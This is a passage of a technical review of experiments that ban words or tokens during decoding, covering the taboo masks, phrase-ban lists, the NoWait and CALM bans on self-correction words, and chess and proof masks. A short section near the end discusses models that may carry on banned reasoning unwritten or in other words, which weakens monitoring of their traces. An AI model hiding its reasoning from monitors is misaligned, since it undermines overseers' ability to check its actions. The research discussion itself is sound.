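Both probabilities come from the model before masking, and the result is in bits. Suppose the model gives "total" a probability of 0.64, "sum" 0.16 and its ninth choice 0.005. Blocking "total" makes the model write "sum", and the injected surprisal is log₂(0.64/0.16), or 2 bits. Blocking its top eight choices makes it write the ninth, and the injected surprisal rises to 7 bits. The projection tax for blocking only "total" would be 1.5 bits, because it depends on the total probability of the unblocked tokens (0.36), not on which of them the decoder picks.

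### How many problems the models still solved

Kamijo and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt contained two worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The main measure was retention, the share of problems a model solves normally that it still solves with the mask. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, retention in per cent was:

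| Model | Base, one token blocked | Tuned, one token blocked | Tuned, eight tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 48 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 | 45 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25 | 90 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 16 | about 5 |

With eight tokens blocked, all four base models kept less than 8%.

In three of the four families, instruction-tuned models kept much more of their accuracy than base models did, even though the injected surprisal was higher for them on average. It was higher because tuned models tend to put more probability on their first choice. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from tuning, but the 70-billion-parameter version gained a lot. In a single run of 100 questions with one token blocked, the larger model kept 36% of its normal accuracy before tuning and 75% after.

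Larger models usually kept more of their solved problems. With one token blocked, the smallest Qwen2.5 model kept 6%, whether or not it was tuned. The tuned 32-billion-parameter model kept 93% with one token blocked and 74% with eight, while its base version kept 59% and 13%. But the trend was uneven. Among the base models, retention was 23% at 3 billion parameters, 8% at 7 billion and 52% at 14 billion. The 72-billion-parameter model did worse than the 32-billion one in both the base and tuned versions.

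Retention counts only losses, not problems that a model gets wrong normally and right with the mask, so by itself it could exaggerate the net effect. Kamijo and colleagues also calculated the ratio of masked to unmasked accuracy, which includes those gains, and found that the two measures moved closely together.

The other tests are harder to interpret. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the answer is a single letter that counts as the start of a word, so the mask blocks the model's chosen letter, right or wrong, and forces a different one. Models did best on TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B kept 53% in its base version and 45% after tuning. Kamijo and colleagues attribute this to the many ways an answer can be phrased in ordinary language, though a name or a date often has few substitutes.

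On HumanEval, where models write short Python functions, every score but one fell to zero. The exception was one model at one setting, which solved one of the 102 problems it normally could. Python requires exact keywords such as "def" and "return", so code that replaces them with synonyms won't run. It also uses leading spaces to group lines, so a rule triggered by leading spaces may have broken the indentation too. But masking doesn't always harm code generation, which did not suffer when Melcer and colleagues blocked only undefined names.

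Masking inside words was just as destructive. Kamijo and colleagues tested this on 100 GSM8K problems with two tokens blocked, masking only the later pieces of words and leaving the starts alone. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B scored 1% this way but 81% when the mask acted at the starts of words, even though masking there injected much more surprisal. A half-written word usually has only one sensible ending, while a new word often has several alternatives. The amount of injected surprisal therefore doesn't predict the damage unless one also knows what the mask removed.

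### Loops and missing answers

Kamijo and colleagues read the outputs for 64 problems that the tuned Llama-3.1-8B solved normally but failed when one token was blocked. The model seldom made just one arithmetic mistake. More often, it never reached a final answer or repeated a short passage until it ran out of tokens.

In one problem, the model had to average 30 minutes and 20 minutes. It normally answered 25. With the mask, it kept returning to 60/2 = 30 and 30/2 = 15 and never gave an answer. In another, it rewrote 216 as 200+16, then as 200+10+6, then as longer and longer sums until it reached the limit.

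These failures look more like losing track of the solution than being unable to do the arithmetic. An odd word forced early in a solution can affect everything the model writes after it.

Doubling the 512-token limit barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's retention, so the limit probably doesn't explain its missing answers, even though masked solutions were often longer. Kamijo and colleagues did not report the same check for the other families. With eight tokens blocked, the tuned OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models wrote 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as usual, so some of their losses at that setting may come from answers that were cut short.

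The main pattern held in two other checks. The first replaced greedy decoding with random sampling. At a temperature of 0.7 and with one token blocked, the base version of Gemma-3-12B scored 41% of its normal accuracy, and the tuned version scored 85%. For Qwen2.5-32B the figures were 53% and 91%. Tuning again did not help Llama-3.1-8B.

The main runs used model weights compressed to 4 bits, so as a second check Kamijo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment at 16 bits. The median difference in accuracy was 3 points, and 47 of 50 comparisons differed by 7 points or less. The largest gap was for the tuned Qwen2.5-14B with two tokens blocked, which scored 44% at 4 bits and 62% at 16. The ranking of base and tuned models is therefore fairly reliable, but some individual scores could be quite inaccurate. The largest models ran only at 4 bits, on 100 questions each.

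### A stress test and a narrow ban

Kamijo and colleagues present their method as a way to study how models handle the constraints of safety rules and required formats in real use. The comparison is reasonable for a mask that intervenes constantly, but a ban on specific content intervenes far less often.

An ordinary greedy answer consists entirely of first choices, so almost every one breaks the taboo rule. Random sampling hardly helps, because a hundred-word solution would almost always include the most likely token somewhere. The bound on lost accuracy under sampling therefore allows accuracy to fall to zero. Even so, the tuned Qwen2.5-32B kept 93% of its accuracy, so most of its correct solutions did not depend on their usual wording.

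A rough calculation shows how much the frequency of intervention matters. Suppose a solution contains 100 blocked words, and each does the same independent damage. If Qwen2.5-7B keeps 48% of its correct answers, it loses about 0.7% of the remaining ones at each blocked word. At that rate, a ban that intervened twice in a solution would lose about 1.5% of correct answers. The damage probably isn't independent, since each forced word makes the text stranger, so two interventions in otherwise normal text may do less harm. But banning a term that the solution needs could do much more.

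*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes a typical narrow ban. A mask checks the recent text for patterns such as email addresses and credit card numbers, and blocks the tokens that would produce them. This should not change the solution to a school maths problem, but it could ruin a customer-service reply meant to give the company's email address.

The models in the taboo experiment also date from 2024 and 2025. The improvement with size and tuning suggests that newer models would keep more of their accuracy, but the reversal at 72 billion parameters makes that less certain.

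### Banning the usual answer

Nguyen and colleagues tested a more targeted ban, in which the mask removed the two words a model would normally use to answer. The task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. The prompt told the model to return exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". One mask allowed only those two labels. Another banned both and allowed only ten substitutes, five for each side, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy in per cent was:

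| Model | No mask | Only the ten substitutes | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6 | 85.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6 | 83.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6 | 80.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6 | 76.0 | 5.6 |

Allowing only the two labels changed no scores except Qwen3.5-4B's, which rose by 0.2 points. Banning them lowered scores by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. The loss could have been much larger, because the ban excluded every answer that the prompt had asked for, but the models mostly still chose a word from the correct side. Nguyen and colleagues call the result promising for content filtering.

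The prompt still required the banned labels, so the test combines a ban with a contradictory instruction. The choice of substitutes may also affect the results. "Good" is a much more common word than "Favorable", and "Critical" can describe a review without indicating whether the reviewer liked the film. If a model were more likely to produce one side's words regardless of the review, that could change its answer in close cases. A fourth condition, with the ten words listed in the prompt, would show how much accuracy the model loses when it is told which answers are available.

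The models also had to answer in one word, so they could not explain their judgment first or use a phrase such as "the reviewer liked it". A ban in ordinary prose leaves much more room to rephrase, so the loss could be smaller there. But that flexibility also makes it harder to suppress a conclusion. When the mask removed the word "Negative", the models still conveyed a negative verdict most of the time.

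### Lists of banned phrases

With a fixed list, much of the damage depends on how the checker turns a phrase into blocked tokens. *Don't Say It!* (2026) gives an extreme example from an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. One forbidden list included the exclamation "per la miseria". The software reduced the phrase to word stems and banned them in advance, including "per" (for) and "la" (the), and the mask blocked 2,171 tokens. A second version checked each word as the model produced it and intervened only if the word was forbidden. It left the harmless tokens available and recorded no violations in 194 outputs.

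A ban on exact words can also be too narrow. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that translation models can produce another inflected form of the banned word instead.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of phrase bans, which aimed to remove expressions that language models overuse in fiction. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. The test compared two ways of banning lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 words and phrases.

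The simpler method blocked the first token of each listed expression. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", blocking "catatonic" also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". With the longest list, a judging model's score for Gemma-3-12B's writing fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. The text became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

The second method acts only after the model has written a complete banned expression. It returns to the expression's first token, makes that token less likely and samples again, much like the backtracking method that Melcer and colleagues used for banned letters. At full strength, it removed all the listed expressions, and the writing scored slightly higher than with no ban. Part of that gain may be due to the judge's criteria, which included repetition.

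Both methods used the same lists, so most of the collapse under the first must have happened because it blocked harmless words and could not go back. Removing thousands of stock phrases did not in itself make the stories worse.

Paech and colleagues also offer a softer version that allows a banned word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and its next choice, "Mural", 0.0005. A mild setting divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to about 0.01. This is still twenty times the probability of "Mural", so another setting that discards unlikely tokens removes "Mural" and the model writes "Tapestry". At a somewhat stronger setting, the method removed about 90% of the listed expressions from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the model was prompted to use them. This exception would not work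 for a safety rule as it stands, because a user could get the forbidden text by asking for it.

The main drawback was that going back and rewriting slowed generation, cutting tokens per second by 69% with 1,000 banned expressions and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, since few applications need such long lists.

The experiments did not measure how either method affects reasoning. The general benchmarks covered only models retrained to avoid the phrases, which is a different intervention. After retraining with the paper's own method, Gemma-3-12B scored between 87.6% and 88.9% on GSM8K, compared with 88.8% before, and between 55.9% and 59.2% on MMLU, compared with 59.0% before. The lowest scores came with the shortest list of banned phrases, so the losses did not grow with the length of the list. Direct preference optimisation, a more common training method,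 lowered the GSM8K score by 2.4 to 4.1 points.

The backtracking method probably has very little effect on mathematics, because it changes nothing until the model completes a banned phrase, and phrases typical of romantic fiction rarely appear in a calculation.

### Telling the model about the ban

A ban can also go in the prompt, without a mask to enforce it. *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 130 reasoning questions under several instructions. One banned 20 filler words, such as "very", "just" and "basically". Another required E-Prime, a form of English without the verb "to be", and a third banned the verb "to have". A comparison prompt had no ban but told the model to check its assumptions and consider alternatives.

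Jehu-Appiah expected the filler ban to have no effect. Instead, overall accuracy rose from 83.0% with the ordinary prompt to 89.7%, more than under any other condition. The ban on "to have" reached 88.4%, the prompt about checking assumptions 87.2% and E-Prime 86.7%. The gains varied widely by task, as these figures in per cent show:

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Filler words banned | "To be" banned |
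|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas | 75.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| Judging confidence | 64.7 | 77.1 | 74.5 |
| Cause and effect | 75.3 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| Classification | 91.5 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| Analogies | 79.7 | 80.4 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 92.3 | 92.0 | 91.7 |
| Syllogisms | 98.5 | 98.0 | 97.1 |

For the word bans, the table includes only answers that followed the rule. Including answers that broke it lowers the overall score for the filler ban to 89.0%, so leaving them out explains little of the gain.

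Jehu-Appiah suggests that any ban that disturbs a model's habitual phrasing makes it reason more carefully, and that bans on filler work best because they are easy to satisfy. Jehu-Appiah acknowledges that this explanation came after the results. It also fits badly with the taboo experiment, which disturbed habitual phrasing far more and lowered accuracy, so it could hold for mild bans at most.

Part of the gain may come from how answers were extracted. The scoring software looked for patterns such as the last letter in bold type. In a sample of Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the ethical dilemmas, responses to the ordinary prompt contained about twice as many bullets, headings and bold phrases as responses to the other prompts. More formatting gives the software more chances to pick the wrong letter. The prompt that banned nothing also raised accuracy on several of the same tasks, which suggests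 that longer or more specific instructions may help on their own. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower with the filler ban, at 82.7% against 84.0%.

Instructing a model to avoid certain words also doesn't guarantee that it will. Between 79.5% and 98.3% of answers complied with the filler ban, depending on the model, and the first attempt at E-Prime broke the rule in almost half of all trials. These results therefore come from models that were told to avoid the banned words but could still write them.

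Telling the model about the ban may still protect capability, because the model can then plan a sentence that doesn't need the banned word. A mask without a warning acts only when the banned word would come next, after the model has already written the start of the sentence. A warning isn't always enough, though. In the letter-ban experiment by Melcer and colleagues, the mask damaged the writing even though the prompt announced the ban. To measure the warning's effect, researchers would have to test the same ban with the prompt alone, the mask alone and both together. Filler words are also an easy case, because an argument loses nothing without "very" or "basically", whereas a word like "wait" can mark the point where a model starts to correct itself.

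## Experiments that ban words of self-correction from reasoning

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, with words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" throughout. These words often introduce a check of an earlier result or a switch to another method. Several research groups have banned them, mostly to save tokens, and the bans usually shorten traces by 10% to 30%. Accuracy often stays about the same but has sometimes fallen sharply on hard mathematics problems. The traces also suggest that models often keep checking their work, using words that aren't banned.

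### Why models write "wait"

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, made this style familiar. Its developers used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, and the resulting traces contained frequent self-checks. Developers then trained smaller models to imitate R1's traces, a process called distillation, and these models reproduced its wording too.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted words of self-correction in 6,023 responses from a small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A response contained 106 of them on average, and 37% of those were "wait". Wrong responses contained twice as many as correct ones. Hard problems can lead to both more checking and more mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the words cause errors.

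One "wait" in a response also makes the model more likely to write another. Ding and colleagues inserted the word once into each of 100 responses that didn't contain it. Over the next 20 tokens, the model's probability of writing "wait" was about 100 times as high as before.

A model that checks its work can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In an example from *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly finds that an expression can take four values, then writes "Wait" and ends up answering 14. To see how common this is, Song and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Thinking give an answer at the end of every sentence of its reasoning, and kept the best stopping point for each problem. Accuracy rose by 8%, with 72% fewer reasoning tokens. A real system couldn't do this, since choosing the best point requires knowing the correct answer, but the result suggests that models often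 reach a right answer and then abandon it.

Of the responses that Ding and colleagues studied, 96% contained "wait" more than once. A ban on the word therefore affects nearly every output, and the mathematical limit on losses under sampling allows accuracy to fall almost to zero. Experiments are needed to measure the ban's actual effect on accuracy.

### Masking a word made of several tokens

A mask blocks individual tokens, but a word may consist of several. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) give the example of "Alternatively" split into tokens 201, 305 and 412. Their decoder lets the model write 201 and 305, then sets the probability of 412 to zero. This avoids the damage Paech and colleagues saw when they blocked the first token of each banned phrase.

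When a banned word spans several tokens, the mask can take effect after the model has written most of the word, and the model must then finish it in some other way. Kamijo and colleagues found that masking in the middle of words was very destructive. Single-token words avoid this problem because the mask blocks them before the model starts writing them.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, use a broader rule in their method, NoWait. They find every token in the vocabulary that contains a banned word and lower its logit so far that the model almost never writes it. They then exempt unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". The banned words also include "any" and "now", which occur inside "many" and "know", so the effect of the ban depends on how careful this manual check is.

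### NoWait and a later test of it

To build their list, Wang and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 32 times on the 2025 AIME and collected the most frequent words of self-correction. The final list has 17 entries. Besides "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", it includes "but", "however", "check", "verify" and "again".

The main test used three models trained with reinforcement learning and three sets of competition problems, of which AMC 2023 is the easiest and AIME 2025 the hardest. Each score is the average of five runs. Traces could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and unfinished traces counted as wrong.

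| Model | Test | Accuracy, no ban, % | Accuracy, NoWait, % | Tokens, no ban | Tokens, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 6,366 | 4,524 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 15,161 | 11,185 |
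| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The ban shortened reasoning traces by 13% to 31% with no consistent loss of accuracy. A 2-point change on the AIME represents only 3 of 150 attempts. For comparison, prompting QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning lowered its AIME 2025 score from 66.7% to 40.0%, so the ban must have left most of the useful reasoning in place.

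Other models did worse. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, wrote 60% fewer tokens on one test, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Three distilled Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think distilled models depend more on the structure of the traces they learned to imitate. Size could also be the reason, since the model trained with reinforcement learning in that comparison had 32 billion parameters.

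Song and colleagues later tested NoWait on six models, four mathematics tests and two science tests. Average accuracy fell for every model:

| Model | Average, no ban, % | Average, NoWait, % | AIME 2025, no ban, % | AIME 2025, NoWait, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7 | 80.8 | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 74.5 | 59.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 69.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 77.5 | 68.3 | 56.7 |
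| DeepSeek-R1-7B (distilled) | 64.9 | 59.4 | 37.6 | 26.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.8 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 53.3 |

Most of the loss came from the AIME. No score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems changed by much more than 2 points, and four of the six models improved on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

The two teams roughly agree about the smaller Qwen3 models but not about Qwen3-32B, which lost 2 points on AIME 2025 in the original test and almost 12 in the later one. Song and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their AIME scores for NoWait are all whole numbers of problems out of 30, so each probably comes from a single run. A single run can easily be off by two problems, or 7 points. However, NoWait scored lower in all twelve AIME comparisons, by 9 points on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The ban probably reduces many models' accuracy on very hard mathematics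 problems, though by an uncertain amount.

### Banning ordinary words for comparison

Yu and colleagues tested whether banning other words would have the same effect, which neither of the other two teams did. Using two distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7-billion-parameter version, they compared the effects of masking about 30 words of self-correction, a similar number of ordinary words chosen at random, and ordinary words that the model used about as often as the self-correction words.

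The tests were BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, AIME 2024 and GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the first attempt, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Test | No ban | Self-correction words | Random words | Equally frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
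| 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B | MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

Banning words of self-correction gave a higher score than either comparison ban in every row, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that these words have a specific role in reasoning and that banning them differs from banning arbitrary words.

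The same figures also suggest that the losses had little to do with self-correction. On AIME 2024, the small model lost 5.0 points with its words of self-correction banned and 5.1 points with equally frequent ordinary words banned. On GSM8K, both models lost slightly more from the bans on ordinary words. Any ban on common words might therefore have lowered scores about as much.

The comparison lists, however, include words that are useful for explaining a calculation, such as "total", "value", "number" and "first", so they may exaggerate how much an arbitrary ban hurts performance. The self-correction list is also broader than its name suggests, with words such as "I", "we", "Let", "Using" and "Assume". A model that can't write "Let" has to introduce a variable another way. The list also omits "but", "however", "check" and "verify", which NoWait bans.

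### How a length limit favours the ban

Yu and colleagues stopped every output at 4,096 tokens, far fewer than these models normally use on hard problems. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same 7B model averaged about 1,900 tokens on GSM8K and 12,700 on AIME problems. Without a ban, it scored 49.5% on AIME 2024 in tests by Song and colleagues, but 21.6% under Yu and colleagues' shorter limit. The small model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, worse than random guessing on questions with ten options, so many of its outputs probably never reached an answer.

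Under such a length limit, a ban that shortens the trace can raise the score by letting more answers finish. The 7B model's results fit this explanation: it gained on MMLU-Pro and AIME 2024, where outputs tend to be long, and lost on GSM8K, where most answers would have finished anyway. When Song and colleagues tested the model with a higher limit, the NoWait ban lowered its AIME 2024 score from 49.5% to 40.0%. The two bans cover different words, so the length limit may not explain the whole difference.

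Yu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, the ban raised this figure from 48.1% to 58.8%, a gain of about three problems. They take such gains as evidence that correct solutions became easier to reach, but the figure would also rise if more of the 16 attempts finished. On multiple-choice questions, finished attempts can also be correct by lucky guessing.

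Ding and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 tokens for the 1.5B model. They banned the eight listed expressions by applying what they call a penalty, set high enough that the model never wrote them. Outputs became about 30% shorter. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points on four mathematics tests and rose by 0.8 and 1.8 on two others. The paper reports a nearly unchanged average, but its six scores average 41.5% without the ban and 40.9% with it.

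In their analysis of errors on MATH500, a set of competition problems, excessive checking and cut-off answers accounted for 86% of failures before the ban and 37% after it, yet accuracy fell slightly, from 79.2% to 77.7%. If the 86% and 37% are shares of all wrong answers, other errors rose from about 3% of the questions to 14%. The ban seems mostly to have turned unfinished answers into finished but wrong ones.

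### Penalties that leave the words possible

In the responses where the 1.5B model used "wait" most, Ding and colleagues found that the word's average probability was 0.88 at the points where the model used it. A soft penalty of 2 on the logit would reduce that to about 0.50. The same penalty would reduce a probability of 0.10 to about 0.015, so it would remove most of the low-probability uses and roughly half of the high-probability ones.

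Lotfi and colleagues penalized 50 words of hesitation and redirection by 0.5 to 4. They mainly studied quantized models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Severe quantization makes reasoning models less accurate and lengthens their reasoning. With 3-bit weights, for example, the 1.5B model's accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average trace grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

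In 139 of its 265 errors, the quantized model reached the right answer but did not give it as its final answer. The penalty reduced these cases to 58 and total errors to 194, which raised accuracy to 61.2%. Across five tests and several forms of quantization, the penalty shortened the 1.5B model's traces by 12% to 23%, while average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

The penalty also helped models at full precision, shortening their traces by 6% to 10% and raising average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points. These figures use the best penalty strength for each model, so they overstate the gains a developer should expect. Accuracy typically varied by 1 to 2 points between strengths, about as much as many of the gains.

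Lotfi and colleagues also used comparison lists. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect, but penalising tokens for mathematics and formatting made traces up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Random words did cause harm in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but those were everyday words and they were banned completely. Most tokens drawn at random from a whole vocabulary would rarely come up in a solution.

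### Waiting until the answer settles

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, leave the model alone until it seems to have found its answer. Their decoder works as follows:

1. At the end of each reasoning step, it copies the text so far and asks the model for a final answer. This trial answer doesn't become part of the real trace.
2. When four trial answers in a row agree, at step 10 or later, it starts to suppress "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm".
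3. The model carries on with its reasoning and decides for itself when to stop.

In the hard version, the decoder masks the three words completely. In the soft version, it begins with no penalty and increases it each time the model uses one of them. Liu and colleagues tested both on four mathematics tests and GPQA, with a limit of 32,768 tokens on the main output. The average results for four distilled R1 models were:

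| Model | Accuracy, no ban, % | Soft penalty, % | Hard mask, % | Change in length, soft | Change in length, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 64.59 | 66.47 | 65.73 | −21.0% | −25.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 70.61 | 72.75 | 72.09 | −14.3% | −18.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 73.16 | 72.92 | 73.23 | −17.6% | −21.6% |
| Llama-8B | 49.95 | 49.90 | 50.20 | −18.4% | −21.1% |

The hard mask saved more tokens than the soft penalty with every model, but neither was consistently more accurate, and their accuracy always differed by less than one percentage point. Gaps that small could be noise, because when Liu and colleagues varied how fast the soft penalty grows, the 7B model's average ranged from 61.9% to 67.1% with no steady trend.

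These results look much better than NoWait's. With the hard mask, the distilled 7B model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 42.2%, whereas NoWait lowered it from 37.6% to 26.7% in tests by Song and colleagues. The delay may explain the difference, because the model can check its work freely until its answer is stable, but so may the fact that CALM bans far fewer words. Liu and colleagues compared CALM with methods that end the reasoning early, not with a ban on the same three words from the start, so their results don't show how much the delay itself helps.

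The choice of banned words seems to matter. On MATH-500, the 7B model scored 92.3% both without a ban and with the three-word mask. Adding "but", "so", "therefore", "however" and "maybe" lowered its score to 90.1%, a loss of 11 problems out of 500. Masking only "but" or only "however" lowered the score by about 1 point. These words can introduce a correction, but they also connect the steps of an ordinary argument. Masking "therefore" made the traces slightly longer, perhaps because the model could no longer use a common word for introducing a conclusion.

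### Words that carry information about the answer

Some research suggests that these words matter more than the results of the bans imply. Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each point in a reasoning trace reveals about the final answer, a quantity called mutual information. According to Ding and colleagues' summary, it peaked at words such as "hmm", "wait" and "therefore", so one might expect banning them to do serious damage.

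The two kinds of result are compatible because mutual information measures association, not the causal effect that a ban tests. A model might write "wait" when its internal state already contains a lot of information about the answer, without needing the word. Masking the word leaves that state intact, and another phrase may work equally well in the text that the model reads back.

The results also depend on how hard the problem is. Easy problems have short solutions and gain little from repeated checks, so both the ban and the penalties look harmless there. Hard problems give a model more chances to make mistakes and more reason to go back and correct them, and NoWait did most of its damage on these problems.

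CALM's pilot study suggests that further reasoning is useful even after the model seems finished. On a set of olympiad problems, trial answers were right 46.0% of the time when four in a row first agreed, while final answers were right 56.4% of the time. Some of that gap may come from forcing the model to give each trial answer in at most 30 tokens. When the three words were masked after the four answers agreed, the model reached nearly the same final accuracy with 19.9% fewer tokens in the rest of its output, so it could still improve on its early answers without writing "wait".

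### Whether the checking stops

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each response included a check of its own reasoning. On GSM8K problems, almost all of the 7B model's responses that included checking without the mask still did so with it. In one masked response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer from 170 to 350. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case with NoWait, in which Qwen3-32B discarded a false solution and then tested the remaining one in both original equations. Without NoWait, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

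Yu and colleagues also tried prompting the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words, instead of masking them. The instruction didn't reliably remove the words, and on MMLU-Pro the model wrote "wait" more often. On GSM8K, however, many of the 7B model's responses no longer included any checking, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7%. Under the mask, the checking continued and accuracy fell by 1.7 points, about half as much. The instruction changed the model's whole style, so the missing checks may not explain all of the extra loss.

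Words that name the subject of a problem are even harder to avoid. In a small pilot experiment, a researcher told two open models not to use a word central to each of 150 questions. Nemotron 3 Super used the word or a synonym every time, and GPT-OSS-120B avoided both in only 14 traces. A separate program that compares texts rated some sentences in those 14 traces as close in meaning to the forbidden concept. This is weak evidence of hidden reasoning, because any correct answer has to stay near the question's subject. The experiment also compared the closest sentence in each trace with an average for unrelated sentences, and the closest sentence will nearly always be closer than an average.

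A model may also carry out a step without writing it down, and a mask on the trace can't block that. Unwritten steps make the model harder to oversee, because developers commonly have a second model review its actions and written reasoning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

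A small loss of capability can therefore mean that the ban removed only wording. This is enough for a developer who wants shorter traces, but one who wants to stop a particular line of reasoning needs separate evidence that it has stopped, because a model that continues it in other words, or without writing it down, may score just as well.

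## Experiments that exclude invalid reasoning steps

Some masks remove steps that break the rules of the problem, such as an illegal chess move or a conclusion that does not follow. A ban on "wait", by contrast, removes the word whether the sentence after it is right or wrong. An output that contains a rule-breaking step is usually wrong anyway, so removing the step can lower accuracy only a little and may raise it a lot. These masks come closest to the theoretical case in which a constraint keeps only good reasoning, though they still allow a lot of bad reasoning. They reliably prevent the errors that their rules describe. Accuracy has usually risen too, but by less than those errors fell, and for some models it has dropped.

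### Chess moves and proof steps

A format checker tracks how far the text has progressed through a grammar. *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) replaces the grammar with a model of the problem, which for chess is the position on the board. Before each move, the checker lists every legal move in standard notation. It then compares this list with what the language model has written of the move so far, and the decoder masks every token that does not continue a legal move.

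Nine open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, played 900 games with the mask and 900 without it against the chess program Stockfish, at five levels of difficulty. In 897 of the unmasked games, the model attempted an illegal move, on average after about five moves. In the other three, the model lost before attempting one. With the mask, the models made no illegal moves, but they lost 898 games and drew two.

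The mask let the games continue but did not make the models good at chess. Ma and Hu aimed to measure only legality and allowed ten tokens per move, too few for reasoning. They also accepted only one notation, so some moves counted as illegal may have been legal moves written differently.

Proofs are a better test of accuracy, because a proof either succeeds or fails. The models had to show that a set of statements could not all be true. Each number stands for a statement that is true or false, a minus sign means "not" and a plus sign means "or", so (−1 + 2) means that 1 is false or 2 is true. Each bracketed statement is a clause. The only permitted step, resolution, takes one clause that contains a number and another that contains its negation, removes that pair and joins whatever remains. The proof is complete when a step leaves an empty clause.

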